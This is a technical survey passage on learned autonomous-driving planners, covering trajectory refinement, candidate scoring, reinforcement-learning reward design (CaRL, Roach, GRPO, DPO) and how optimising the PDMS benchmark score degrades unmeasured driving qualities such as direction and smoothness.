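*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLRE, which uses gradients to produce candidate trajectories and an exact test to choose among them. CLRE starts with a plan from an existing planner such as VAD. Gradient descent then adjusts the plan's acceleration and steering to optimise a smooth objective, which rewards progress and penalises leaving the original path or coming close to other road users. This objective represents the ego vehicle as three circles and other road users as ellipses.

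Because the cost has many local minima, CLRE runs the descent from eight starting points, including braking, accelerating and swerving. It then checks every result with rectangles instead of circles and ellipses. A candidate fails if the ego vehicle comes within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position at any of 12 moments over three seconds. Of the candidates that pass, CLRE picks the one with the lowest cost. If none passes, it follows the centre of the route.

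In one scene, the lowest-cost candidate overlapped a pedestrian's predicted position by 30 centimetres. The exact test rejected it in favour of a candidate with 96 centimetres of clearance. The smooth cost included a penalty for that pedestrian, but the other terms outweighed it.

On all 220 Bench2Drive routes, CLRE raised VAD's Driving Score from 42.3 to 55.9 and reduced collisions from 117 to 97. Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested each version on the first 36 routes:

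| Version | Driving Score | Route completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.6 | 75.2% | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without exact overlap test | 58.3 | 74.4% | 17 | 5.40 |
| Without progress term | 53.1 | 57.6% | 2 | 0.79 |
| Without added speed limit and braking control | 61.6 | 75.6% | 16 | 4.98 |

The car drove almost the same distance with and without the overlap test, so more driving does not explain the extra seven collisions. But the collision counts are small. If both versions crashed at the same underlying rate and collisions were independent, a gap this large would still appear about one time in four. The result is consistent with the known weaknesses of circles and soft penalties, but it does not prove that the exact test caused the improvement.

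Removing the progress term prevented most collisions but lowered the Driving Score by more than 10 points. Average speed fell from 2.4 to 1.6 m/s, and the car finished 15 routes instead of 22. Hu and colleagues caution that a stalled car may never reach the dangerous part of a route, so the lower collision rate may not mean safer driving.

The overlap test is also only as accurate as the predicted positions. It checks only the most likely motion of each road user. Checking every motion with a probability of at least 10 per cent would have raised the share of moments with no acceptable candidate from 11.2 to 22.6 per cent.

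### When the best candidate is missing

PDM-Closed can move only one metre to either side of the lane centre. If a parked van blocks the lane and passing it requires a two-metre shift, none of the 15 candidates moves far enough, and the planner can at best stop behind the van. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners in rare and difficult situations. PDM-Closed passed a parked car in only one of ten overtaking scenarios, the one without oncoming traffic. Its overall score of 42 per cent was still the best of the planners tested.

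A larger set of candidates helps, though sometimes only a little. Doubling Hydra-MDP's set from 4,096 to 8,192 trajectories raised PDMS from 82.6 to 83.0. Even a dense set can miss the good trajectories when they lie in a narrow range. Rao and colleagues found a stopping scene where the good trajectories along one line of endpoints spanned only 30 centimetres, and moving the requested endpoint 5 centimetres sideways changed PDMS from 100 to 0.

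The best candidate may also be in the set but ranked too low. For Hydra-MDP, Rao and colleagues found that the best trajectory among the scorer's top 64 had a PDMS 3.2 points lower on average than the best in the full set. For ZTRS, the difference was 6.0 points.

### Labels from traffic that does not react

The simulator that produces the labels replays the recorded motion of other road users, so a label can be too low or too high. Suppose a candidate pulls into the next lane just ahead of another car. If the replayed car drives into the ego vehicle's side during the lane change, the candidate gets a collision label of 0, although a real driver might have made room. If the ego vehicle is fully in the lane and the replayed car hits it from behind, the ego vehicle is not at fault and the label is 1, although a real driver might have had to brake hard. A network trained on these labels could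 be too cautious about some merges and not cautious enough about others.

Published comparisons do not show how much this matters. SparseDriveV2's high Driving Score on Bench2Drive shows that selecting trajectories by predicted score can work in traffic that reacts. But Wang and colleagues point out that Bench2Drive also differs from NAVSIM in its longer drives and in how it converts plans into steering and braking commands.

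### Rare failures

Scoring a fixed set of trajectories supplies examples of crashes, which recordings of human driving lack. Where the human driver slowed for a pedestrian, many trajectories in the set do not, and the simulator labels those that hit the pedestrian as failures. But most failures are easy to recognise, such as a sharp turn off a straight road. The network learns more from near misses, which depend on rare scenes. All the trajectories scored in one scene involve the same pedestrian, so a larger set cannot replace recordings of other pedestrians.

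*HMAD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains its planner three times as often on difficult scenes, such as unprotected turns, hidden junctions and sharp curves. Without this repetition, the planner's collision score fell from 98.7 to 89.9 and its EPDMS from 65.9 to 59.0, while its progress score rose from 64.9 to 83.2. The repetition seems to have made the planner more careful. These results come from NAVSIM v2's small warm-up set, so the exact differences are uncertain.

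### Choosing the overestimated candidate

A planner that picks the highest predicted score tends to pick trajectories whose scores the network has overestimated. Suppose one safe candidate has a correct predicted score of 0.95 and all the others would crash. For each of the others, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the network misses the crash and predicts more than 0.95. With 64 dangerous candidates, the chance that at least one beats the safe one is

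$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 6\%$$

With 1,024 dangerous candidates it is 64 per cent, although the scorer is as accurate as before. In practice, errors rise more slowly because similar trajectories tend to get similar predictions.

Rao and colleagues tested this by adding 960 new trajectories to the top 64 candidates of six planners. The table shows how PDMS changed for the best available trajectory and for the one a single scorer chose. The last row shows how much PDMS improved with two scorers instead of one.

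| Change in PDMS | ZTRS | GTRS | Hydra-MDP | iPad | RAP-DINO | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | +1.47 | +0.50 | +0.49 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| Chosen by one scorer | −1.49 | −1.50 | −1.75 | −1.88 | −1.49 | −1.89 |
| Gain from a second scorer | +1.77 | +1.45 | +1.85 | +2.34 | +2.25 | +2.18 |

For all six planners, the larger pool contained better trajectories, but the planners chose worse ones from it. Adding the second scorer roughly offset this decline, because both networks now had to overrate a poor trajectory for it to be chosen. The planners still didn't get the full benefit of the larger pool, since the two scorers sometimes made the same mistake.

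Hydra-MDP chose better trajectories when it had a larger set to choose from, but its scorer had trained on every trajectory in that set. Using a scorer is riskier on trajectories unlike those it trained on. When Xu and colleagues ran TOAD's search with the GTRS-A scorer, which had learned from a fixed set, DrivoR's EPDMS fell from 54.6 to 24.7. With SparseDriveV2's scorer, it fell to 40.1. Both scorers rank their own candidates well, so ordinary benchmark results don't reveal this weakness.

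Even with DrivoR's scorer, the search had to stay near the original plan. Removing the term that kept it there lowered the score by 4.5 points, and iPad's score started to fall after more than five rounds. Zhu and colleagues also found that TOAD slightly worsened driving direction, which PDMS does not count. TOAD produced a worse trajectory than the original in 21 to 35 per cent of NAVSIM v2 scenes, depending on the planner, though usually only because the car made slightly less progress.

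Stricter checks reduce these losses but also reject useful changes. When Xu and colleagues stopped the search as the scorer's confidence fell, and accepted a new plan only if DrivoR's own scorer also rated it higher, results with the two unsuitable scorers recovered to 54.2 and 54.8, about the level of DrivoR without search. Rao and colleagues found the same trade-off in DriveTTO. The full method rescued about 102 of the 198 scenes in which the original plan scored zero, but it reduced 41 other scenes to zero and lost more than 20 points in 118 scenes. An extra check early in the search cut the number of scenes with these large losses to 52, but it also halved the number of rescued scenes.

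## Reinforcement learning with the score as the reward

Reinforcement learning trains the planner itself to produce high-scoring trajectories. The planner acts with some randomness, a simulator scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The full score, including all its gates, thresholds and fault rules, serves as the reward.

### The slope of an average

Suppose a planner with weights $w$ gives each possible trajectory $a$ a probability $\pi_w(a)$, and let $R(a)$ be the trajectory's score. The planner's average score is

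$$J(w) = \sum_a \pi_w(a)\,R(a)$$

The weights change only the probabilities. Each $R(a)$ is a fixed number, so the jumps between one trajectory's score and the next do not matter, and the slope is

$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla \pi_w(a) = \sum_a \pi_w(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log \pi_w(a)$$

The second step uses $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$ to turn the sum into an average over trajectories that the planner would pick, which sampling can estimate. The computer draws some trajectories, scores them, and averages $R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_w(a)$. This estimate is called a policy gradient. Probabilities must add up to one, so making some trajectories more likely makes the others less likely.

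Jaeger and Geiger point out that if the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, maximising the average reward leads to the same optimum as minimising cross-entropy. Imitation with cross-entropy can therefore be seen as a special case of reinforcement learning in which only the human's action is rewarded, whereas a driving score also rates actions that no human took.

The parked van shows how well the estimate works. As before, the planner's clearance $c$ varies normally with a mean $\mu$ of 0.2 metres and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 metres. The score is 0.958 if the car clears the van and 0 if it hits it. For a normal distribution,

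$$\frac{\partial \log\pi}{\partial\mu} = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

A pass with 25 centimetres of clearance contributes $0.958 \times 0.05/0.01 = 4.8$ per metre to the estimate, and a pass with 15 centimetres contributes −4.8. Most contributions cancel like this. A slope of 0.52 per metre remains because about 2 passes in 100 end in a collision and contribute nothing to the cancellation. An estimate from 100 passes has a standard error of 0.89, so more than a quarter of such estimates would push the car towards the van.

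Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score leaves the average slope unchanged but can reduce the noise. With a baseline of 0.958, safe passes contribute zero and each collision contributes at least 19 per metre in the right direction. The standard error falls to 0.34, though one batch in ten still contains no collision and gives an estimate of exactly zero. With 10,000 passes, the standard error is 0.034.

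Now suppose the planner has learned to leave 0.5 metres on average. The collision probability is

$$\Phi(-5) \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or 3 in 10 million. It would take about 3.5 million passes to see one collision, so a realistic batch contains no information about the remaining risk.

The same thing happens at a mean of 0.2 metres if the spread shrinks to 4 centimetres. The margin a planner learns therefore depends on both the score and how randomly the planner drove during training. If its randomness fades early, it may end up with a narrow margin, because a wider one does not raise the score. Common training methods include a small bonus for randomness, which slows the loss of randomness.

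### From one plan to a whole drive

In a closed-loop drive, the planner takes many actions and may receive a reward after each. The simplest method, REINFORCE, weights each action's gradient by the sum of all the rewards that follow it. If the car merges perfectly and crashes a minute later for an unrelated reason, the merge becomes less likely too. These errors average out over enough drives, but they make the gradient estimate very noisy.

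One remedy is to discount later rewards. Another is to train a second network, the value function $V$, to predict the sum of future rewards from the current state. The planner then learns from the advantage, which in its simplest form is

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Suppose the network expects 40 more points, the car brakes for a pedestrian, and the network then expects 45. With no immediate reward and no discount, braking has an advantage of +5, whatever happens later in the drive. This is less noisy than waiting for the outcome, but wrong whenever the value function is wrong, as it usually is early in training.

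A policy gradient is also exact only for the planner that collected the samples. REINFORCE discards them after one update, which is wasteful when each sample needs a simulator. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the most common method in this literature, reuses them for several updates. It compares the new and old probabilities of each action through the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ and maximises

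$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip limits $\rho$ to the given range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well can rise to 0.12. Beyond that the gradient is zero, and the planner must collect new samples before it can move further.

Jaeger and colleagues tested how much to reuse each batch of driving data when training Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA. Roach originally made 960 small updates per batch. Settings developed for Atari games make 16 updates with a learning rate 25 times as high. Switching to them cut training from 32 hours to 22 and raised the Driving Score from 22 to 33, though scores varied by 10 to 14 points between training runs. Combining the higher learning rate with the original 960 updates gave a score of 2.

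### Groups and pairs

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without a value function. The planner samples several trajectories for the same scene, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's average. Preference training goes further and keeps only the ranking. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the planner learns from pairs in which one trajectory, $a^+$, is better than the other, $a^-$:

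$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_w(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the planner before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the new planner close to it. The loss falls as the better trajectory gains probability relative to the worse one. DriveDPO, a planner from 2025, builds its trajectory pairs using rule-based safety scores and similarity to human driving.

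The table shows what each method would do with the same four scores. The PPO column assumes that the value function predicted 0.80.

| Score | PPO advantage | GRPO advantage | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | +0.16 | +0.36 | better than the other three |
| 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.30 | better than two |
| 0.54 | −0.26 | −0.06 | better than the crash |
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.60 | worse than the other three |

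In preference training, the choice between scores of 0.96 and 0.90 counts as much as the choice between 0.96 and a crash, unless the designers select the pairs to prevent this. GRPO keeps the sizes of the differences, but if every trajectory in a group crashes, or every one scores 0.958, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the scene. In the van example with a mean clearance of 0.2 metres, a group of two trajectories contains a collision 4 or 5 per cent of the time, and a group of eight 17 per cent.

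Larger groups did help in *DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026), a camera-based planner trained on NAVSIM. Imitation alone gave a PDMS of 86.7. GRPO raised it to 88.4 with groups of two, 89.1 with four and 89.6 with eight, and groups of ten brought no further gain.

### Rewards that keep the car parked

A planner may maximise a reward without driving well. *CarPlanner*, for example, reports a CLS of 31.8 for a version rewarded with collision and road terms alone. The two versions already described scored 90.4 with a reward for closeness to the human path and 94.1 with the collision and road terms added to it.

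The car had learned to stay almost still. It starts in a safe position on the road, so under this reward moving can only lose points. Its progress score was 33.1, and many drives presumably fell below nuPlan's 20 per cent progress gate. The car was also less safe, with a collision score of 95.7 compared with 99.2 for the version with all the terms. Its comfort score of 48.8 suggests that it often braked hard from its starting speed.

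Lu and colleagues' planner at Waymo also had a reward with only collision and road-edge terms, but it still drove instead of staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to the planner's simultaneous training on human driving and to the use of replayed traffic, in which a car that stops may be hit from behind. In traffic that reacts to the car, staying parked would earn the best possible reward.

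Rewarding closeness to the human path gets the car moving, but it brings back some weaknesses of imitation. *CarPlanner* acknowledges that this reward may keep the planner from finding solutions better than the human's.

Other designers reward agreement with rules. Roach's reward, for example, adds up terms that compare the car's speed, position and heading with those a simple rule-based planner would choose. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that stays put through a green light loses little reward and has no risk of a collision. Roach sometimes learned to do this and wait for the next red.

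This behavior eventually disappeared in many training runs, but Jaeger and colleagues found the trained planners still slowed down for green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached the light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. They suspect it slowed down to catch the next red light.

### Paying only for progress along the route

To avoid such loopholes, they gave their own planner, CaRL, a reward that resembles the Driving Score:

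$$r_t = RC_t\prod_j p_{t,j} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during step $t$. A whole route is worth at most 100 points, so the car cannot collect reward forever by waiting. The drive ends if the car collides, leaves the road, or runs a red light or stop sign, and the car then earns no reward for the rest of the route. $T$ subtracts 1 more point for a collision or for running a red light.

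The factors $p_{t,j}$ reduce the reward when the car commits lesser faults. The speeding factor falls from 1 to 0 as the excess speed rises from 0 to 8 km/h. A short time to collision gives a factor of 0.5. The comfort factor is $1 - 0.5\,n/6$, where $n$ is how many of the six comfort bounds the car exceeds. Suppose the car covers 0.1 per cent of the route in one step while driving 4 km/h too fast, with a short time to collision, and outside two comfort bounds. It earns $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.83 = 0.02$ points instead of 0.1.

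The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, so a planner can break the comfort bounds and still earn some reward. An untrained planner steers and brakes almost at random, so it breaks these bounds all the time. If that reduced the factor to zero, nearly every action would earn nothing. The reward would be flat again, this time across all the driving the planner was able to try, and would not distinguish good actions from bad ones. The penalty $T$ also has to be small, because an untrained planner crashes often and a large penalty would teach it not to set off.

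This reward gives far less guidance than Roach's, and at first it worked less well. The table shows Driving Scores on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes, each one to two kilometres long. The mini-batch size is the number of samples averaged in each update.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (agreement with rules) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

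Each figure is an average over five training runs. With the larger batches and Roach's reward, the planner got stuck standing still on many routes, which earned high rewards for position and heading. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. One hypothesis in the paper is that the noise in small batches had helped the planner escape such behavior. The route-completion reward does not favor standing still in this way. The lead of 38 over 34 is small relative to the variation between runs, but the drop to 2 is large.

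Large batches also let many simulators run in parallel. CaRL trained on 300 million samples, which at ten samples per simulated second is almost a year of non-stop driving. Training took a week on eight A100 graphics processors, and CaRL reached a Driving Score of 64. PlanT, an imitation planner, came within 2 points of CaRL. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, scored 73, but it has the unusual advantage of receiving the type of each upcoming dangerous situation from the simulator.

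A nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier, and originally nothing in the reward discouraged a crash after the route was finished. The planner became aggressive and rushed to make progress. Jaeger and colleagues added a constant bonus for every step survived, which makes up 60 per cent of the available reward. With this change, the planner reached a CLS of 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reacting traffic.

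They then tried a reward closer to nuPlan's own formula, which adds time to collision, comfort and speed to progress, using the benchmark's weights. Trained with twice as many samples, the policy scored 93.9 and 93.1, ahead of PDM-Closed's 92.8 and 92.1. Some of the gain may come from the extra samples, but the comfort score rose from 89 to 97, as expected when the reward includes comfort directly.

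The same kind of reward made driving worse in preliminary tests in CARLA, where a parked car earns full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. A planner is less likely to learn to stop in nuPlan, because the car starts at the human's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. A reward that copies the metric therefore works only if the planner can also learn to get from random driving to a high score.

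### The price of a crash

The weights in a reward also imply how many crashes are acceptable. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a collision. Driving then scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of test to published rewards and finds that they favour driving over staying parked even for cars that crash far more often than human drivers do.

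Drivers in the United States average several hundred thousand kilometres between crashes reported to the police. If a reward gives one point per kilometre, the collision penalty must be several hundred thousand points for driving to be worthwhile only at that crash rate or better. But a policy that crashes every 100 metres early in training would then learn only to stay parked. A penalty that reflects how safe people want the finished car to be may therefore be useless during training.

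CaRL's reward takes the side of learning. On a one-kilometre training route, a collision costs 1 point directly, as much as the car earns in 10 metres. A good driver has more to lose, because the crash also forfeits the rest of the route. But the discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second shrinks that loss. At 5 m/s, close to CaRL's average speed, the car earns 0.05 points per step, so the discounted value of driving on is

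$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.99} = 5 \text{ points}$$

Suppose the car can pull out now, with a probability $p$ of crashing, or wait one second and go safely. Waiting is worth $5 \times 0.99^{10} = 4.5$ points, and pulling out is worth $5(1-p) - p$. On this simplified calculation, pulling out scores higher whenever the risk of a crash is below 8 per cent. The real reward discourages risk more strongly, since a close approach halves the reward the car receives for the next 50 seconds of driving in CARLA. Nobody chose the 8 per cent threshold directly, because it follows from a discount factor that designers usually pick to make training converge.

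This trade-off remains even with gates. In PDMS, progress cannot make up for a crash in the same scene, but training maximises the average over all scenes, so gains elsewhere can offset the crash. Raising the progress score by 5 points in every scene adds about 2 points to the average PDMS, enough to offset crashes in about 2 per cent of scenes.

### Camera-based planners and the reward for one plan

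CaRL and *CarPlanner* receive the exact positions of other road users. Most camera-based planners that use reinforcement learning have trained on NAVSIM, where the reward is the PDMS of a single four-second plan. The planner decides only once, though some papers call this closed-loop training because a simulator carries out the plan.

DriveFine and *ReflectDrive-2*, a planner from the car maker Li Auto, both write a trajectory as a series of symbols, as a language model writes text. DriveFine, for example, divides each position coordinate into steps of 5 centimetres and assigns a probability to each. The probabilities of the chosen symbols supply the $\log\pi$ that a policy gradient needs. Training begins with imitation. The planner then samples a group of trajectories for each scene, the simulator scores them, and the group-relative update follows. Both add a penalty for departing too far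 from the imitation-trained version.

DriveFine also has a separate set of layers for revising its first drafts, which Dang and colleagues train on the difference in score between pairs of trajectories. Unlike ordinary preference training, this method uses the size of the difference. It raised PDMS from 89.6 to 90.3, and trying out the layers' own revisions during training raised it to 90.8.

In ReflectDrive-2, the same network drafts a trajectory and edits it, and only the edited version earns a reward. Editing added 0.3 points before reinforcement learning and 1.9 afterwards. *ReflectDrive-2* attributes the larger gain to cooperation, in which the planner learns to produce drafts that are easy to improve. The drafts may also have become worse on their own, since nothing rewarded a draft for being good without editing.

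| Planner | PDMS | Collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFine, imitation only | 86.7 | 98.0 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 81.6 |
| DriveFine, with GRPO | 89.6 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| DriveFine, with revision | 90.8 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 95.2 | 85.5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 87.3 |
| ReflectDrive-2 | 91.0 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 89.4 |
| Human drivers | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |

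The figures here for ReCogDrive, which combines a vision-language model with a diffusion planner, come from *ReflectDrive-2*. Dang and colleagues list ReCogDrive at 89.6, so differences of a point between papers mean little.

In DriveFine, every sub-score in the table improved. ReflectDrive-2 has the highest total of the planners but the lowest scores for collisions and time to collision of any row, including DriveFine before reinforcement learning. It makes up for them by exceeding the human drivers on progress, which is possible because the total is an average of gated scores. Without editing, reinforcement learning raised its progress score from 82.2 to 89.3, which by itself should add nearly 3 points to PDMS. The total rose by only 1.4, from 87.7 to 89.1, so other sub-scores must have fallen.

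The score also depends on which of its plans the planner selects. When *ReflectDrive-2* used the true PDMS to pick the best of six plans, the planner scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers. So the trained planner could already produce much better plans than the ones it selected on its own.

Scoring one plan takes little compute because the simulator only moves a few rectangles for four seconds and needs no new camera images. Dang and colleagues needed only one pass over the training scenes. But the planner does not practise recovering from its own errors, and nothing that happens after four seconds affects the reward.

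### Camera-based planners that drive during training

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a camera-based planner from Qualcomm that learns by driving whole routes in the CARLA simulator. They started with a vision-language model trained to imitate 3.1 million samples of an expert program's driving, then froze it and trained a small network to correct its plans. The network shifts the planned path sideways at four points and adjusts the target speed. A fixed controller turns the corrected plan into steering, throttle and brake. PPO treats the controller as part of the simulator, so no gradient has to pass through it.

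Reinforcement learning with CaRL's reward raised the imitation planner's Driving Score on longest6 v2 from 18.4 to 39.9, and the share of the route completed from 21 to 47 per cent. The imitation planner had failed on all 36 routes, and the new planner succeeded on a quarter of them. A version that output steering and throttle directly, without building on the imitated plan, scored 33.9.

| Samples | Mini-batch | Driving Score |
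|---|---|---|
| none (imitation only) | – | 18.4 |
| 10 million | 256 | 12.7 |
| 40 million | 1,024 | 25.3 |
| 100 million | 4,096 | 39.9 |

After 10 million samples, the planner drove worse than before reinforcement learning began. Shi and colleagues attribute this to training failing to converge with a small mini-batch. They increased the number of samples along with the mini-batch size, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The score was still rising steeply at the largest mini-batch they tried.

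The results on Bench2Drive's short routes are much less striking. SimLingo, the imitation planner CLEAR is based on, scored 85.1, and CLEAR with the same language model scored 85.9. That difference is well within the variation between runs, which can be about 5 points. CLEAR was better at overtaking but worse at obeying traffic signs, with a success rate of 68 per cent compared with SimLingo's 83. Closed-loop training helps mainly on long routes, perhaps because small errors have less time to build up on a 150-metre route.

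Shi and colleagues also point to ReCogDrive, which scored 71.4 on Bench2Drive after reinforcement learning that rewarded only single plans. SimLingo scored far higher without any reinforcement learning, so the two planners must differ in other important ways, and the single-plan reward may not be the cause of ReCogDrive's lower score. No published comparison among these planners trains the same network with a reward for single plans and again with a reward for whole drives.

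### Samples, simulators and a starting point

Collecting CLEAR's 100 million samples took about six days. Each copy of CARLA needs about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory to render camera images, so Shi and colleagues ran 64 copies on 32 older processors and the planner on eight newer ones. This setup produced about 190 samples a second. CaRL, which needs no camera images, collected about 500 a second. CaRL's network has 2 million weights, compared with about a billion in the language model behind CLEAR.

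Simpler simulators are much faster. GIGAFLOW, a system in which copies of one planner drive all the cars, produces over a million samples a second. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it needed a trillion samples to reach a CLS of 93.8 in nuPlan's reacting traffic, while CaRL reached 93.1 with a billion. GIGAFLOW also varies the reward weights at random during training and gives them to the planner as input, so designers can choose the balance between caution and progress afterwards.

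*CarPlanner* trains without the simulator. A network predicts the motion of other road users once, and the planner learns against this fixed forecast. Training therefore needs about as little compute as imitation, and two consumer graphics cards were enough. But the planner never trains in traffic that responds to it. It beat PDM-Closed by 4 points in replayed traffic but scored half a point lower in reactive traffic. CaRL trained in both kinds of traffic, and its two scores differ by less than a point.

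A planner can also learn habits that suit only its simulator, as Roach did with CARLA's long red lights. Neither CaRL nor CLEAR has driven a real car. Shi and colleagues tested CLEAR on real recordings from nuScenes, where its plans averaged 0.49 metres from the human path, closer than those of planners trained on nuScenes. This is an encouraging sign that CLEAR can interpret real images, but distance to the human path is a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Another planner, RAD, trains in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes, which narrows the gap in appearance between simulation and reality.

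Every camera-based planner described here started from imitation. Shi and colleagues say that training a model of this size from scratch by reinforcement learning would take too much computing power. Exploration is also a problem because, as Jaeger and Geiger explain, if random actions almost never lead to a better reward, all actions look equally bad and learning cannot begin. A planner that already drives passably reaches junctions and overtaking manoeuvres where its choices affect the score. But it also starts with the habits of the drivers it copied, and a penalty for departing from those habits, like the one in DriveFine, limits how far the reward can correct them. CaRL shows that a planner can learn without any human or expert driving, but only with exact positions as its input and hundreds of millions of samples.

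## What happens to driving when the score itself is optimised

Training on the score removes the gap between the loss and the score, but the score is still an imperfect measure of good driving. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A planner trained by imitation keeps to the correct side of the road because human drivers did, so a score can rank such planners fairly well without checking which side they drive on. Once the score replaces recordings of human driving as the target, nothing in training preserves good habits that the score doesn't measure.

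In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took planners that other teams had released, compared a version from before optimisation with one from after it, and retrained nothing. They write the score of a plan $u$ as a chain of four steps:

$$S(u) = G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

The controller and vehicle model $T$ carry out the plan, $m$ measures the resulting motion, $h$ turns the measurements into sub-scores, and $G$ combines them. A difference between two plans can have no effect on the score because $G$ omits a sub-score, because $h$ is flat on either side of a threshold, or because $T$ smooths the difference away before $m$ measures it. Zhu and colleagues call these the score's three blind spots.

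### Seven planners before and after

The table gives results on NAVSIM's 12,146 ordinary test scenes, with all scores between 0 and 1. The first five planners changed from imitation to reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense changed from expert labels to score labels, and TOAD added its search to the unchanged DrivoR planner.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) |
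|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
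| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

Heading jitter measures how much a planned path wobbles. If $\theta_i$ is the direction of travel during the $i$-th half-second of the plan, the jitter is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{7} \left|\theta_{i+1} - 2\theta_i + \theta_{i-1}\right|$$

A straight line or a steady curve has a jitter of zero. A plan that swung 8 degrees to one side and then back, switching direction every half-second, would have a jitter of 1.7 rad. This is about the average for ReCogDrive-2B after reinforcement learning.

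PDMS rose for all seven planners, although TOAD's gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Lane keeping fell for every planner except NoRD. Heading jitter more than doubled for three planners that generate their own trajectories. It hardly changed for GTRS-Dense, which chooses from a fixed set of trajectories and so cannot produce jitter that isn't already in the set.

### Wrong-way driving

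PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect by shifting route-following plans sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres at the same speed, which put some in an oncoming lane. They kept 42 pairs in which both the original and the shifted plan avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly the same progress and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort. The shifted plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the lane direction, but the mean PDMS of the two groups differed by 0.00002.

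In the 42 pairs, adding driving direction to the average with a weight of 5 would have lowered the wrong-way plans' score by 0.28, and making direction a gate would have lowered the score by 0.80.

TOAD's search shows how optimisation can exploit the omission. On NAVSIM v2's difficult scenes, one round of search raised the PDMS of the candidate with the highest predicted score by 0.008, but lowered its driving-direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD does not simply drive that candidate; its penalties keep the search near the original plan, and the trajectory it chose after ten rounds scored 0.93 for direction. When the search used a version of the score that included direction, compliance rose from 0.993 to 0.994 on the original scenes. That version also used a different trained network and different weights, so the added term may not be the only cause.

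### Motion inside the comfort bounds

Planners fail NAVSIM's comfort test in only 0.14 per cent of evaluations. The test limits several quantities, and for DiffusionDrive v1, its successor v2 and the human drivers, even the quantity closest to its limit averaged only about a third of it. One of the checks can never fail because NAVSIM's vehicle model always outputs zero sideways acceleration.

The bounds leave so much room below them that very different plans earn the same score. In the 274 scenes where several of DiffusionDrive v2's 800 candidates tied for the highest PDMS, the tie included 147 candidates on average. Within these groups, heading jitter ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 rad.

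Zhu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in closed-loop nuPlan tests of Plan-R1, a planner that generates trajectories as sequences of symbols. Reinforcement learning raised its CLS from 0.855 to 0.889 in replayed traffic and from 0.810 to 0.877 in reacting traffic. The largest forward or backward jerk in a drive also rose, by 18 per cent in replayed traffic and 24 per cent in reacting traffic. The comfort score did not clearly change in replayed traffic and fell by less than 0.01 in reacting traffic.

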